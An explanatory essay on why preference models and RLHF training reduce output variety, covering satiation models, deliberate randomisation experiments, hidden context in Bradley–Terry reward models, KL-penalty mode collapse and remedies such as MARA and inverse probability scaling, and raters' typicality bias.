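### Random-choice models that beat the true model

A model can fit choices better without explaining them better. *Patterns of brand choice when consumers follow a dynamic satiation process* describes a simulation that produced purchase records for artificial consumers who followed McAlister's satiation model, in which each product adds to a stock of attributes that drains over time. The paper then compares how well the satiation model and six random-choice models predicted those records. The simple random-choice models did better than the satiation model that had generated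 the data.

The beta-binomial model was among the winners and did particularly well. In that model, each person has a fixed probability of buying a brand, the distribution of these probabilities across people follows a flexible curve, and each purchase is independent of earlier ones. It has very few quantities to estimate.

Fitting the satiation model requires estimating each attribute's weight and ideal level, and how much of the stock remains from one purchase to the next. For the group as a whole, the study first inferred preference rankings from the purchases and used them to estimate the weights and ideals. It then searched for the retention level that made the purchases most likely. The first step is probably a weak point, because satiation had already affected the purchases behind those rankings. McAlister's original test had an advantage here because she asked her students to rank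 the drinks directly.

The study concludes that variety seeking amounts to zero-order choice "at the aggregate level", but this need not be true of each person. If a thousand people strictly alternate between two lunches, and half of them start with each, 500 people eat each lunch every day. A model that treats every choice as a coin toss predicts those totals correctly, but half the time it is wrong about which lunch a given person wants next. A canteen manager could use it to decide how much to cook, but it would not be suitable for recommending lunch to one person.

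The satiation model may do better with improved estimation. *Satiation and switching* (Sarigöllü, 1998) proposed a method that estimates the retention level from purchase data, and reported that in simulations it could separate random switching from switching due to satiation. *A Threshold Model for Discontinuous Preference Change and Satiation* (2021) reports that letting tastes shift abruptly greatly improves fit on two panel data sets of real purchases. Its model can also identify which product attributes people have tired of. The simulation is still a useful warning for anyone who tests recommendation models. If adding a user's history does not improve predictions, the user may have no taste for variety, or the model may be too hard to estimate from the available data.

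### People who want to toss a coin

Some economists think that people switch on purpose even when they have no reason to tire of an option. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, had 80 students in Los Angeles choose repeatedly between pairs of lotteries. In one pair, the first lottery paid 10 or 90 tokens with equal chance, while the second paid 32, 45, 45 or 56 (20 tokens were worth a dollar). The researchers paid each student for only one of these choices, picked at random, so nobody could collect a variety of lotteries by switching.

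When other questions came between the repetitions, 90% of the students changed their answer to at least one question. In another part of the experiment, the same question came three times in a row and the students knew it would. Even then, 71% gave different answers at least once. Nearly all the switching involved questions where neither lottery was clearly better. The students could also pay one token (five cents) to have a computer toss a coin for them, and 29% did so at least once. In a questionnaire afterwards, most of those who had switched when a question was repeated in a row said they had done it deliberately, typically to hedge or diversify.

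Agranov and Ortoleva argued that neither changing tastes nor mistakes could easily explain the switching within a row, since a student's tastes should not change in the seconds between identical questions. They acknowledged that this is an assumption, and that a model in which tastes do shift from second to second would fit their data. In a later review, *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (2022), they describe similar behaviour outside the laboratory. A German university admissions system asked applicants for several rankings and used one chosen at random. Applicants had no strategic reason to vary their rankings, but 14% submitted inconsistent ones.

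If people do want to mix, a fitted score can't show it. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, study a person who chooses probabilities directly. Let p be her chance of choosing A. In the most common version of their model, she picks the p that maximises

p × s(A) + (1 − p) × s(B) − [p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

The first two terms are the average score of what she gets. The rest is a bonus for mixing, which is zero if she always picks the same option and peaks at 0.69 for an even split. The Bradley–Terry formula again gives the best p. If A scores 0.69 and B scores 0, she chooses A two-thirds of the time, exactly like someone who always prefers A but makes mistakes.

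The two people need different treatment. For the one who makes mistakes, always getting A is worth 0.69, while her own choices are worth 0.46 on average. For the one who likes to mix, always getting A is also worth 0.69, but her preferred mixture is worth 1.10. A system that always serves A therefore corrects the first person's errors but leaves the second worse off. Neither is like the woman who chose A, A, B, since even the person who likes to mix would accept A three times in a row if the coin fell that way.

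Choices from menus of different sizes might separate a taste for variety from noise. *Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2018) shows that in its model of deliberate mixing, adding an option to a menu can make someone more likely to choose an option already there, because the two options complement each other. Random utility never allows this. But most preference data contain only pairs, and even larger menus would not distinguish the version with the bonus above from random utility.

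Recent experiments suggest that most switching between lotteries is error. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues argue that the options in Agranov and Ortoleva's hard questions were very close in value to the students, while those in the easy questions were far apart, with nothing in between. In that design, a statistical analysis can't separate the difficulty of a question from the closeness of the options. They ran a new experiment with 37 test pairs, 30 of them in the missing middle range, and found that people switched more as the options got closer in value. People's explicit choices to randomise also did not match how often they switched when they answered the same question repeatedly.

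In another experiment by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, people paid for a coin toss only 4.5% of the time. Still, 56 of the 221 participants (about 25%) paid for one at least once, which is close to the 29% in the original study. The researchers don't dispute that some people like to randomise, but they argue that this doesn't explain most inconsistency.

In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney (2026) tested whether people want the mixtures they make. In an online experiment, 900 participants first set the odds between two lotteries. Later, they set the odds between one of those lotteries and the mixture they had made. Someone who wanted the mixture should put all or nearly all the weight on it. Among the answers that had initially mixed the two lotteries, fewer than 15% fit this pattern, while at least 75% fit a noisy preference for one of the lotteries. Adeney concludes that people will usually be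 better off with the option they choose most often than with a mixture that copies their choices.

This supports always serving A to someone who wavers over a single decision. It tells us much less about meals or music, because these experiments removed the usual reasons for wanting a change. Participants didn't consume one lottery before choosing the next, so they couldn't tire of it.

### Differences between people

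The same ambiguity arises when many people contribute to one data set. Suppose 60% of the comparisons favour A and 40% favour B. The fitted score of A will be higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.41, in each of these cases:

| What produced the 60/40 split | What would serve people best |
|---|---|
| Sixty people always want A and forty always want B | Give each person their own favourite |
| Everyone prefers A but picks B by mistake 40% of the time | Always give everyone A |
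| Everyone wants A three days in five and B on the other two | Rotate A and B for each person |

Suppose a system always gives everyone A. In the first case, forty people never get what they want. In the second, everyone is satisfied. In the third, everyone gets the wrong thing two days in five.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's judgements but is not an input to the model. Their examples include a rater's identity, random error and the day of the week. What someone ate yesterday would also count. They proved that when a Bradley–Terry model is fitted to comparisons with hidden context, its scores rank the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, a model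 flexible enough to give each option any score, and comparisons spread evenly over all pairs.

The Borda winner can lose to another option in a direct vote. Suppose 60 people in 100 like curry best, then pasta, then soup, while the other 40 like pasta best, then soup, then curry. Curry beats both alternatives by 60 to 40, so its average win rate is 60%. Pasta gets only 40% against curry but beats soup every time, so its average is 70%. The fitted model puts pasta on top, even though most people prefer curry. If we take soup out of the data, curry wins, so the top score depends partly on which other options were compared. The 60 curry lovers also have a reason to lie, because curry would come first if they said they preferred soup to pasta.

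The parallel with voting is not exact. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites Dai and Fleisig's objection that elections have a fixed list of candidates, while a chatbot can produce a vast range of related answers and changes as developers collect more data.

A more important consequence for unusual work is that Borda count gives little weight to strong feelings. Siththaranjan and colleagues built an artificial example with options numbered from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 are worth their own number to everybody. Options from 0.8 up are worth twice their number to half the people and nothing to the other half. Each option's average value is therefore its number, so option 1 is the best on average. But by their definition of Borda count, option 1 wins only about 55% of its comparisons, while the safe option 0.79 wins about 89%. When they fitted an ordinary preference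 model to simulated comparisons, its scores closely followed the Borda count rather than the average value.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. But if the hidden context shifts every option's value by independent random amounts from the same distribution, the fitted ranking will match the ranking by average value under mild conditions. Ordinary slips may come close to meeting this condition. Reactions to strange or experimental work probably don't, if people disagree about it more than they do about familiar work. Still, it isn't clear that strong feelings should count for more. The researchers point out that a system that caters to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

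Their proposed remedy is for the model to give each answer a distribution of scores. One version uses a bell curve, with a mean μ and a spread σ for each answer. The chance that A beats B is then

Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²) )

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. Another version spreads the probability over a list of possible scores, so it can represent an answer that people either love or hate. One comparison can't pin down the spread. A 60/40 split fits a gap of 0.25 with a combined spread of 1 equally well as a gap of 1 with a combined spread of 4. The model has to learn the difference from how each answer does against many others.

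The method can detect that information is missing. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested it on a public data set from Anthropic in which raters judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They calculated how much of the variation in scores the visible text explained. With the bell-curve version, the share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 when they combined the two without labelling which question the raters were answering. The drop showed that the combined data contained a hidden conflict.

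They then used the distributions to make the model more cautious, by judging each answer on a score near the bottom of its range. On prompts designed to trick the model, this reduced how often it scored a harmful answer above a safe one, from 25% with standard training to 13%. Accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. This is sensible for safety, but the same rule would mark down a poem that half the readers love and half can't stand. Someone who wanted more variety would have to use the spread differently, for example as a sign that one answer won't suit everyone.

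A wide spread could come from stable differences between people, one person's changing wishes, or careless rating, and the spread alone doesn't show which.

### When variety is literally treated as noise

Critics sometimes say that preference models treat people's taste for variety as noise. This is true when a choice depends on something the model doesn't take as input, such as the previous meal. The Bradley–Terry formula then treats that influence as random error. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind makes the estimated shares more precise, but it doesn't separate that influence from the rest of the error.

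Calling a person's switches between options "noise" is misleading if she likes to mix and is happy to let a coin toss decide. The fitted probabilities describe her correctly, and she loses out only if a system uses the scores to pick one winner. For someone who switches by mistake, treating the switch as noise is right.

A service with ordered histories can test which description fits by training one model with each user's earlier choices and another without them, then comparing their predictions of the same users' later choices. If the model with the histories does better, some of the apparent noise was a pattern. That pattern still may not be a taste for variety, because regular changes in prices, stock or visitors can also produce one. The thesis *Variety-seeking in product choice behavior* criticises many models fitted to purchase records because they separate repeat buying from switching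 without showing why people switched. Its own consumer panel recorded people's reasons for switching brands along with their purchases.

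## Why does training on one score per answer favour a single answer?

Training on a reward model's scores can make a chatbot repeat itself, even if the scores are exactly right. One reason is that a score for a single answer leaves out how much that answer adds to what the person already has. The other is that a chatbot gets the highest average score by giving the top-scoring answer every time.

### Three jokes for a speech

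Suppose someone asks for two jokes for a wedding speech, and the system has three candidates. Two are almost the same joke about the groom's cooking, and they score 1.0 and 0.98. The third is about the couple's dog and scores 0.8. If the system scores each joke separately and picks the pair with the highest total, it will pick the two cooking jokes, because they total 1.98 and the best mixed pair totals 1.80.

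Nobody would tell both cooking jokes in one speech. If a near-copy of a joke already in the set keeps only a tenth of its score, the cooking jokes are together worth about 1.10, while the mixed pair is still worth 1.80. This value depends on the whole set, so separate scores can't replace it. Raising the dog joke's score above 0.98 would fix this pair, but the system would then wrongly rank the dog joke above the second cooking joke when someone wanted only one of those two.

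### Why the average doesn't reward mixing

A chatbot usually writes answers one at a time, so repetition shows up when someone asks again or when many people ask the same thing. Without a KL penalty, training maximises the average score of the model's answers. If the model tells the three jokes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, that average is

1.0 × p₁ + 0.98 × p₂ + 0.8 × p₃

This expression is linear, meaning that each probability is multiplied by a fixed score. Moving one percentage point of probability from the dog joke to the first cooking joke raises the average by 0.002, however often the model already tells the cooking joke. Because repeats never lose value, the average is highest when the model always tells the first joke. If two jokes tied for the top score, any mixture of them would do equally well, but variety can never raise the average above what a single top answer achieves.

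Even a tiny majority can lead a model to give only one answer. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) give an example in which people prefer one answer to another by 51 to 49. The fitted scores differ by only 0.04, but a model that maximises the score gives the preferred answer every time.

### What the KL penalty preserves

A KL penalty makes the best solution less extreme. Let ref(y) be the reference model's probability of giving answer y, and p(y) the trained model's. Training then maximises

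average score − β × Σ p(y) ln( p(y) / ref(y) )

where β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best p, we can define a target distribution:

target(y) = ref(y) × e^(score(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging gives score(y) = β ln( target(y) / ref(y) ) + β ln Z. If we put this into the first formula, the reference model's probabilities cancel and leave

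β ln Z − β × Σ p(y) ln( p(y) / target(y) )

Training can't change Z, and the sum is zero when p equals the target and positive otherwise, so the target is the best solution. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) gives a similar short derivation, but the result is older and also underlies DPO.

The table shows the solution for four answers that the reference model gives equally often, with scores of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7.

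| β | Best answer | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 26% | 24% | 21% |
| 0.1 | 64% | 24% | 9% | 3% |
| 0.02 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.005% | 0.00003% |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a score gap of 0.1 means that people prefer the best answer to the second-best 52.5 times in 100. At β = 0.02, the trained model gives the best answer 148 times as often as the second-best. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers commonly use a β of 0.001, at which the same gap makes the best answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so the effect depends on the size of β relative to the scores.

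*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same solution but concludes that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer the reference model can give keeps some probability. This is true, but at β = 0.02 the fourth answer would appear about once in 3.3 million attempts. GX-Chen and colleagues use the more practical standard that every high-scoring answer should have a high probability.

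Developers usually stop training before the model reaches the target, so these figures show the direction of training rather than what a finished chatbot does. The target is also calculated as if the scores were neutral about unusual answers. If raters favour familiar text, the effect is stronger, because the target then raises the reference model's probabilities to a power above one.

### When the good answers score the same

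GX-Chen and colleagues studied the target by comparing answers in pairs, which removes Z:

ln( target(A) / target(B) ) = ln( ref(A) / ref(B) ) + ( score(A) − score(B) ) / β

If A and B have the same score, the last term is zero, and the trained model should favour A over B by exactly as much as the reference model did, whatever the value of β. Equal scores often occur in training on mathematics, where every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong one earns 0. Suppose the reference model gives one correct answer 15% of the time, another 1% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. Once training has removed nearly all the wrong answers, the model gives the first correct answer about 94% of the time and the second about 6%. Both have become more common, but the ratio is still 15 to 1, and a weaker penalty wouldn't change it.

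When the scores differ, β determines whether the model favours the better answer or the more familiar one. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' examples, the better answer scores 1.0 and the familiar one 0.75, but the reference model gives the familiar one about 6.7 times as often. The target gives both the same probability when β is about 0.13. With a larger β the familiar answer is more likely, and with a smaller β the better one is. Other pairs of answers are equally likely at other values of β, so no single value will generally keep all the good answers common.

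Other work, including *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) and *Beyond Mode Collapse*, attributes lost diversity to the usual penalty, reverse KL divergence. Reverse KL averages over the trained model's answers, while forward KL averages over the reference model's. A common rule of thumb is that reverse KL makes a model settle on one kind of answer and forward KL makes it cover them all. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this rule holds for models too simple to match the target, but a flexible model can get close to the target with either form of KL.

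They also worked out the best solution under a forward-KL penalty:

β × ref(y) / (Λ − score(y))

where Λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. For the four answers in the table, at β = 0.02, this gives 91%, 5%, 2% and 2%. The other answers do better than under reverse KL, so the direction makes some difference, but the best answer still dominates. If two answers have the same score, the reference model's ratio again survives.

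The remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose, called MARA, is to adjust the scores. The developer first sets a threshold for a good answer. The good answer that the reference model gives most often becomes the anchor, and every good answer then receives

score(anchor) + β × ( ln ref(anchor) − ln ref(y) )

In the 15-to-1 example with β = 0.02, the rarer answer gets a bonus of 0.054, just enough to cancel the imbalance. MARA also removes any difference in score between answers above the threshold, so it makes sense only if the developer is willing to treat those answers as equally good.

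In a simple test, a small language model received full reward for writing either 1 or 2. In all but one of the ordinary training runs, it ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. With MARA, the model produced both about equally often in many runs.

The results for creative questions were mixed. The better of two MARA versions gave an average of 4.6 distinct kinds of answer per question, compared with 4.0 for the base model and about 3.9 for two standard training methods. It also scored better on a separate reward model. But its score on a measure of variety in meaning was 0.19, no higher than the standard methods' scores and below the base model's 0.22. This may be because MARA evens out the probabilities of individual texts, and many differently worded texts can make the same point. In a search for drug-like molecules, MARA found about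 4% more unique high-scoring molecules on each of two tasks at the lower of two quality thresholds. The variety of their structures changed little.

### Matching people's proportions

MARA makes all good answers equally likely, but Xiao and colleagues want a model to give each answer as often as people prefer it. They show that ordinary RLHF misses this goal even with a perfect reward model.

One of their example prompts is "Please suggest a drink." Suppose that 60% of people prefer tea to coffee and the reward model's scores match this exactly, but the reference model suggests coffee 90% of the time. At β = 1, the target multiplies the share of people who prefer each drink by how often the reference model suggests it. Tea gets 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and coffee gets 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the trained model suggests tea only 14% of the time, largely ignoring the majority. At β = 0.1, it suggests tea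 86% of the time, which underserves the 40% who prefer coffee.

Xiao and colleagues would replace the KL penalty with a bonus for spreading out, so that training maximises

average score − Σ p(y) ln p(y)

This is the formula Fudenberg and colleagues used for a person who likes to mix, extended to more than two answers. Its best solution makes each answer's probability proportional to e^score, which gives tea 60% and coffee 40%. Xiao and colleagues looked for every bonus that depends only on an answer's probability and produces this match for all possible scores. They obtained a differential equation whose solutions are this bonus plus terms that don't change the best probabilities.

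The plain version worked badly on real text. Nearly all of the enormous number of possible texts are gibberish, so a model that gets a bonus for spreading its probability across many texts can put a lot of it on gibberish, even if each such text scores poorly. For one small model, perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is from word to word, reached about 2,300, compared with 7 for ordinary RLHF. The researchers then limited the bonus to texts with a high enough probability under the reference model, and kept the KL penalty for the rest.

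Xiao and colleagues measured how far each model's preferences between pairs of answers were from the reward model's, where zero is a perfect match. The distance fell from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B, two small open language models. But the outputs also became less varied, as their entropy, a standard measure of spread, fell from 1.05 to 0.79 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.85 to 1.71 on OPT-1.3B. The researchers suggest that the restriction to likely texts may be the cause.

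Comparing exact texts also creates a difficulty. When the researchers sampled two answers to the same prompt, the reference model usually gave one of them nearly all of the pair's combined probability. Length may explain part of this, because a text's probability is the product of its words' probabilities, which shrinks as the text gets longer. A model could recommend tea most of the time and still give each text that recommends it a tiny probability, because there are many ways to word the recommendation.

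Matching proportions is not always desirable, since some votes for coffee may be mistakes. Xiao and colleagues want proportions to match only for questions that depend on personal opinion.

### How common answers crowd out equally good ones

The training target cannot fully explain the result of the test with 1 and 2. Both numbers earned the same reward, so the trained model should have kept the base model's ratio between them. Unless that ratio was already extreme, something else must have removed one of the numbers from nearly every ordinary run. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) traces this kind of loss to the path training takes.

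In their simplified model, each answer has one adjustable number, and raising it makes the answer more likely. Training without a KL penalty changes that number at a rate of

probability of the answer × (its score − the average score)

A model learns only from answers that it produces. A common answer receives its reward more often than a rare one, so its probability increases more.

Consider a mathematics problem with two valid proofs, A and B. Both earn full marks and wrong proofs earn nothing, but at first the model writes A three times as often as B. Solving the equations gives these results:

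| Stage of training | Proof A | Proof B | Wrong proofs | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 10% | 60% | 3 |
| Wrong proofs down to 10% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 8 |
| Wrong proofs down to 1% | 95% | 4% | 1% | 24 |

B is never worse than A, but A gains nearly all the probability that the wrong proofs lose. With a KL penalty, the best solution would keep the ratio at 3.

Sinha and colleagues overstate the case when they call collapse inevitable under this kind of training, even with a KL penalty or a bonus for randomness. If every answer has the same score, the term in brackets is zero and nothing changes. In the example above, the ratio also grows more slowly as the wrong proofs disappear. A KL penalty pulls the ratio back towards the reference model's, and Sinha and colleagues accept that such penalties soften the effect. Still, the feedback does occur, and *Anchored Policy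 Optimization* describes a similar loop in mathematical training, where penalising mistakes can also strengthen whichever approach is already dominant.

As a remedy, Sinha and colleagues propose inverse probability scaling, which divides each reward by how common the answer is. If the model writes 16 proofs, of which 12 are A and 4 are B, and each has a reward of 1, the scaled reward is 1/0.75, or 1.33, for each copy of A and 1/0.25, or 4, for each copy of B. Training settles when each answer's probability is proportional to its score, so equally good answers become equally common.

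The researchers tested inverse probability scaling on HypoSpace, a set of reasoning problems for which every valid answer is known. Compared with ordinary training, it raised the share of valid answers that a small language model found from 16% to 44% on problems about cause and effect, from 32% to 90% on puzzles about three-dimensional blocks, and from 9.5% to 61% on logic problems.

In a search for molecules, they also reported that the number of unique high-scoring molecules rose from 5,695 to 7,371 on one task and from 1 to 1,478 on a harder one. The second result needs caution because the standard method they compared against may have been unusually weak. Sinha and colleagues' version of that method found only one such molecule in 5,000 evaluations, while GX-Chen and colleagues' version found its first 100 in about 1,400 evaluations on a task of the same name.

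The remedy works best when the model's outputs fall into answers that can be counted. If a model writes 16 poems and no two are identical, each has a frequency of 1/16, so the scaling multiplies every reward by 16 and favours none of them. Someone would first have to decide which poems count as the same. Bradley–Terry scores are also a problem, because only the differences between them matter. Scores of 2 and 1 are equivalent to scores of 102 and 101, but probabilities proportional to the scores would be 67% and 33% for the first pair and almost equal for the second.

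### Variety as a hedge

GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) argue in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* that variety is also the rational response when a system doesn't know which score is right. They replace the single reward with a list of possible rewards, each with a probability, and judge several answers together by the best one.

Suppose that 60% of people who ask for a joke want a pun and 40% want a dry one-liner. A joke of the right kind is worth 1, and the other kind is worth nothing. If we average over people, a pun is worth 0.6 and a one-liner 0.4, so the best model tells only puns. Now suppose the model writes two jokes for each person and only the better one counts. If p is the chance that each joke is a pun, the average result is

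0.6 × (1 − (1 − p)²) + 0.4 × (1 − p²)

The first part covers people who want a pun and get at least one, and the second covers people who want a one-liner and get at least one. The total peaks at 0.76 when p is 60%, compared with 0.60 for a model that tells only puns. A mixture is best only when it is uncertain which kind of joke a person wants and several answers are scored together. If everyone wanted a pun, a model that tells only puns would still be best, even if the score counted the better of two jokes.

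Some people can still miss out on the kind of joke they want. If 60% want puns, 30% want one-liners and 10% want limericks, a model with two attempts does best by telling puns two-thirds of the time, one-liners one-third of the time and no limericks. With five attempts, the best share of limericks rises to 17%. These figures assume that the model writes each joke independently. In the case with only puns and one-liners, a model that planned its two jokes together would write one of each and please everyone.

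The researchers tested the method on mathematics problems with four possible rewards, each favouring correct answers of a different length. Standard training produced mostly answers of 400 to 1,600 characters, while the new method produced answers of all four lengths and was just as accurate. In another experiment, eight judges marked each problem, and in the hardest version only one had the right answer. The method worked better with the bad judges than standard training did.

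In these experiments the researchers supplied the possible rewards. A developer would have to estimate them, perhaps from distributions of scores like those that Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted. But those distributions don't separate real differences in taste from careless rating. The argument also covers only hedging, not satiation.

### Is the single number to blame?

A reward can consist of one number (a scalar reward) and still favour variety. McAlister's satiation model gives each drink one number, but that number depends on what the person drank before, so always choosing the top-scoring drink produces variety.

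A reward model can also give a single score to a set of answers. For the wedding speech, it could score jokes in pairs, giving the two cooking jokes 1.10 and the mixed pair 1.80. The argument about averages then applies to pairs instead of single jokes, so the system would always choose the same mixed pair. This is fine for one wedding, but someone who asks for two new jokes every week would need a score that also takes the earlier jokes into account.

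Sometimes the goal is a particular mix of outputs. If a developer wants a model to imitate a fair coin, no fixed scores for heads and tails will make an even split the only best solution, because unequal scores favour one side and equal scores make every split equally good. *MaD-RL* (2026) avoids this by calculating rewards from how often each kind of output appears among the model's samples. Heads then gets a lower reward when it is too common, although each sample still receives a single number. Inverse probability scaling works in a similar way, and other methods reward measured variety directly.

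The usual score contains no information about the person's history, the other answers or the model's own habits. The training program can track the model's habits by counting its outputs, but accounting for the person's history and the other answers requires different preference data. Developers could ask raters to judge whole sets of answers, though choice bracketing, the effect of considering options together, might then exaggerate how much variety people want.

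## Do human raters and reward models mark down the unusual?

Training can make a chatbot repeat itself even when every score is right. If raters also favour familiar text, unusual answers start with lower scores, and training makes them rarer still. Some evidence suggests that raters do favour familiar text, but text is often both unusual and bad, so it is hard to tell which quality they dislike. Tests on creative writing suggest that the scores from standard reward models mostly don't reflect originality, which is a different fault from penalising it.

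### The typicality-bias hypothesis

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters have a typicality bias, meaning they favour familiar, predictable text over equally good unusual text. They base this on several ideas from psychology. One is the mere-exposure effect, which Robert Zajonc described in 1968: people tend to like things more simply because they have met them before. Another is processing fluency, or how easily someone takes something in. People tend to judge text they process easily as truer and better. A rater who has met the comparison "time is a river" many times understands it at once, but "time is a pickpocket" takes her a moment longer, so she may like it less.

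To test the idea, the researchers needed a number for typicality. They used the probability that a base model gives to an answer, since a base model learns from a huge amount of text and gives higher probabilities to the kind of text that appears often. They assumed that the score of an answer y has this form, apart from a noise term:

score(y) = true value(y) + α × ln ref(y)

Here ref(y) is the base model's probability of the answer, and α is the weight that raters give to typicality. If α is positive, the more typical of two equally good answers gets the higher score.

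The main test used HelpSteer, a public data set in which people graded answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that had the same correctness grade, and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to see whether the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness grade. It did, with α estimated at 0.57 using one base model (Llama 3.1 405B) and 0.65 using another (GLM 4.5). Each estimate had a standard error of 0.07, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival got the higher helpfulness grade about 59% of the time. When the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, α was slightly lower, at 0.46 and 0.49.

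They also checked four other preference data sets with five smaller base models, sampling 2,500 pairs from each. The preferred answer was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. This is weaker evidence of a bias, because most of these data sets don't grade correctness separately, and better answers may also be more probable. Also, GPT-4 labeled one of the data sets, and another mixed human and machine labels.

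### How training magnifies a small bias

Under a KL penalty of strength β, the best solution multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by e^(score/β). If the score includes α × ln ref(y), that factor contains an extra ref(y)^(α/β). Combining it with the ref(y) already there gives

target(y) ∝ ref(y)^γ × e^(true value(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". When two answers are equally good, the second factor is the same for both, so only the exponent γ can change the ratio of their probabilities. Without a typicality bias, γ is 1 and the trained model keeps the reference model's ratio, as GX-Chen and colleagues found. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, γ is 6. If the reference model produces one joke twice as often as an equally good one, the trained model should produce it 2⁶, or 64, times as often. With β = 1, the ratio would be only 2.8.

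Zhang and colleagues describe the bias as a tiebreaker that matters most when many answers are about equally good. In one of their examples, they asked a chatbot five times to "Tell me a joke about cars" and got the same joke about a flat tyre each time. When they asked for several jokes with a probability for each, they got five different ones.

However, the measured α of 0.57 can't be used directly in this formula, because it was estimated from the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Suppose two answers have 200 tokens each, and one is twice as probable as the other. Their log-probabilities differ by 0.69 in total but only by 0.0035 per token, so the more probable answer gets a bonus of 0.002. At β = 0.1, this bonus raises the ratio of their probabilities from 2 to 2.04, whereas using 0.57 directly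 in the formula would raise it to 104.

The bias could still have a large effect, because answers often differ by much more than this per token. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, studied pairs of short stories by language models that differed by 0.3 to 0.45 per token on average. A reference model could write conventional and odd stories equally often despite a gap of 0.4 per token between them, because there are many more possible odd stories, though each is far less probable. If HelpSteer's α held for stories, every conventional story would then get a bonus of 0.23. With that bonus, a conventional story would win only 56 comparisons in 100 against an equally good odd one, but at β = 0.1 the trained model should write conventional stories about ten times as often as odd ones.

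### Other explanations for the HelpSteer result

Of two equally correct answers, one may still be worse because it rambles, uses an odd word or jumps between points. These faults also make text harder to predict. A rater may mark the answer down for them rather than for being unusual, and the fit would then overestimate how much she likes typical text.

*Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows how often unusual wording fails. The researchers collected 8,618 ratings of individual expressions from 26 professional writers, who read the passages closely. In the main study, half the passages came from *New Yorker* fiction and half from two open language models. The researchers counted an expression as creative if the writer found it original, it made sense by itself and it fitted its context. They also measured how rare its word sequences were in a huge collection of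 text.

Writers were more likely to find rarer expressions creative, and the odds roughly doubled with each standard deviation of rarity. But they found only about 9% of the rarest quarter creative, and some of the expressions they found creative used quite ordinary words, such as "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers." Rarer expressions were also less likely to fit their context in text by language models, but not in human text. Since raters of chatbot answers mostly read text by language models, they may often be right to choose the more predictable answer.

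Nik Khah and Bahreini tried but failed to produce pairs of equally good stories that differed only in predictability. They first raised the model's temperature, a setting that makes less likely words more common. This made the stories less predictable but also damaged some of them. One story had a map that showed a river, then said the river had not existed for centuries. They also picked less predictable stories from the model's ordinary output, but some of those were broken too. They then read eight pairs without knowing which story was which. They gave three of the eight less predictable stories a score of 2 or lower out of 5 for coherence, compared with one of the more predictable stories. They judged the more predictable story better in six pairs, and also more creative in six. Eight pairs are too few for firm conclusions, especially as the researchers had picked four of them for being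 extreme. Still, HelpSteer could contain the same overlap between unpredictable and incoherent text.

Style is another possible explanation. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that preference models chose structured answers 89.5% of the time and longer ones 60.1% of the time in its tests. Headings and numbered lists follow regular patterns, so a preference for tidy formatting could look like a preference for typical wording. Longer texts can also look more typical, because the opening words are the hardest to predict and count for less in a long text's average. The HelpSteer fit did not adjust for formatting or length.

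Reward models may also learn to favour the style of particular language models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that reward scores correlate with the probability that a panel of language models assigns to an answer. It suggests that some reward models have picked up the style of the model families that wrote much of their training data. If so, the answers most familiar to these reward models would be those that resemble other chatbots' writing, which is not necessarily familiar to human readers.

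### A bias or a taste?

Even if raters prefer familiar text of equal quality, this may reflect a real taste. Someone who asks how to descale a kettle wants instructions she can follow at once, and ordinary wording helps her. Zhang and colleagues use correctness as a proxy for an answer's true value and count the effect of typicality as bias. For the kettle instructions, this would count part of their usefulness as rater error. "Bias" is a fairer word when someone wants a fresh metaphor but picks a worn one because she understood it faster.

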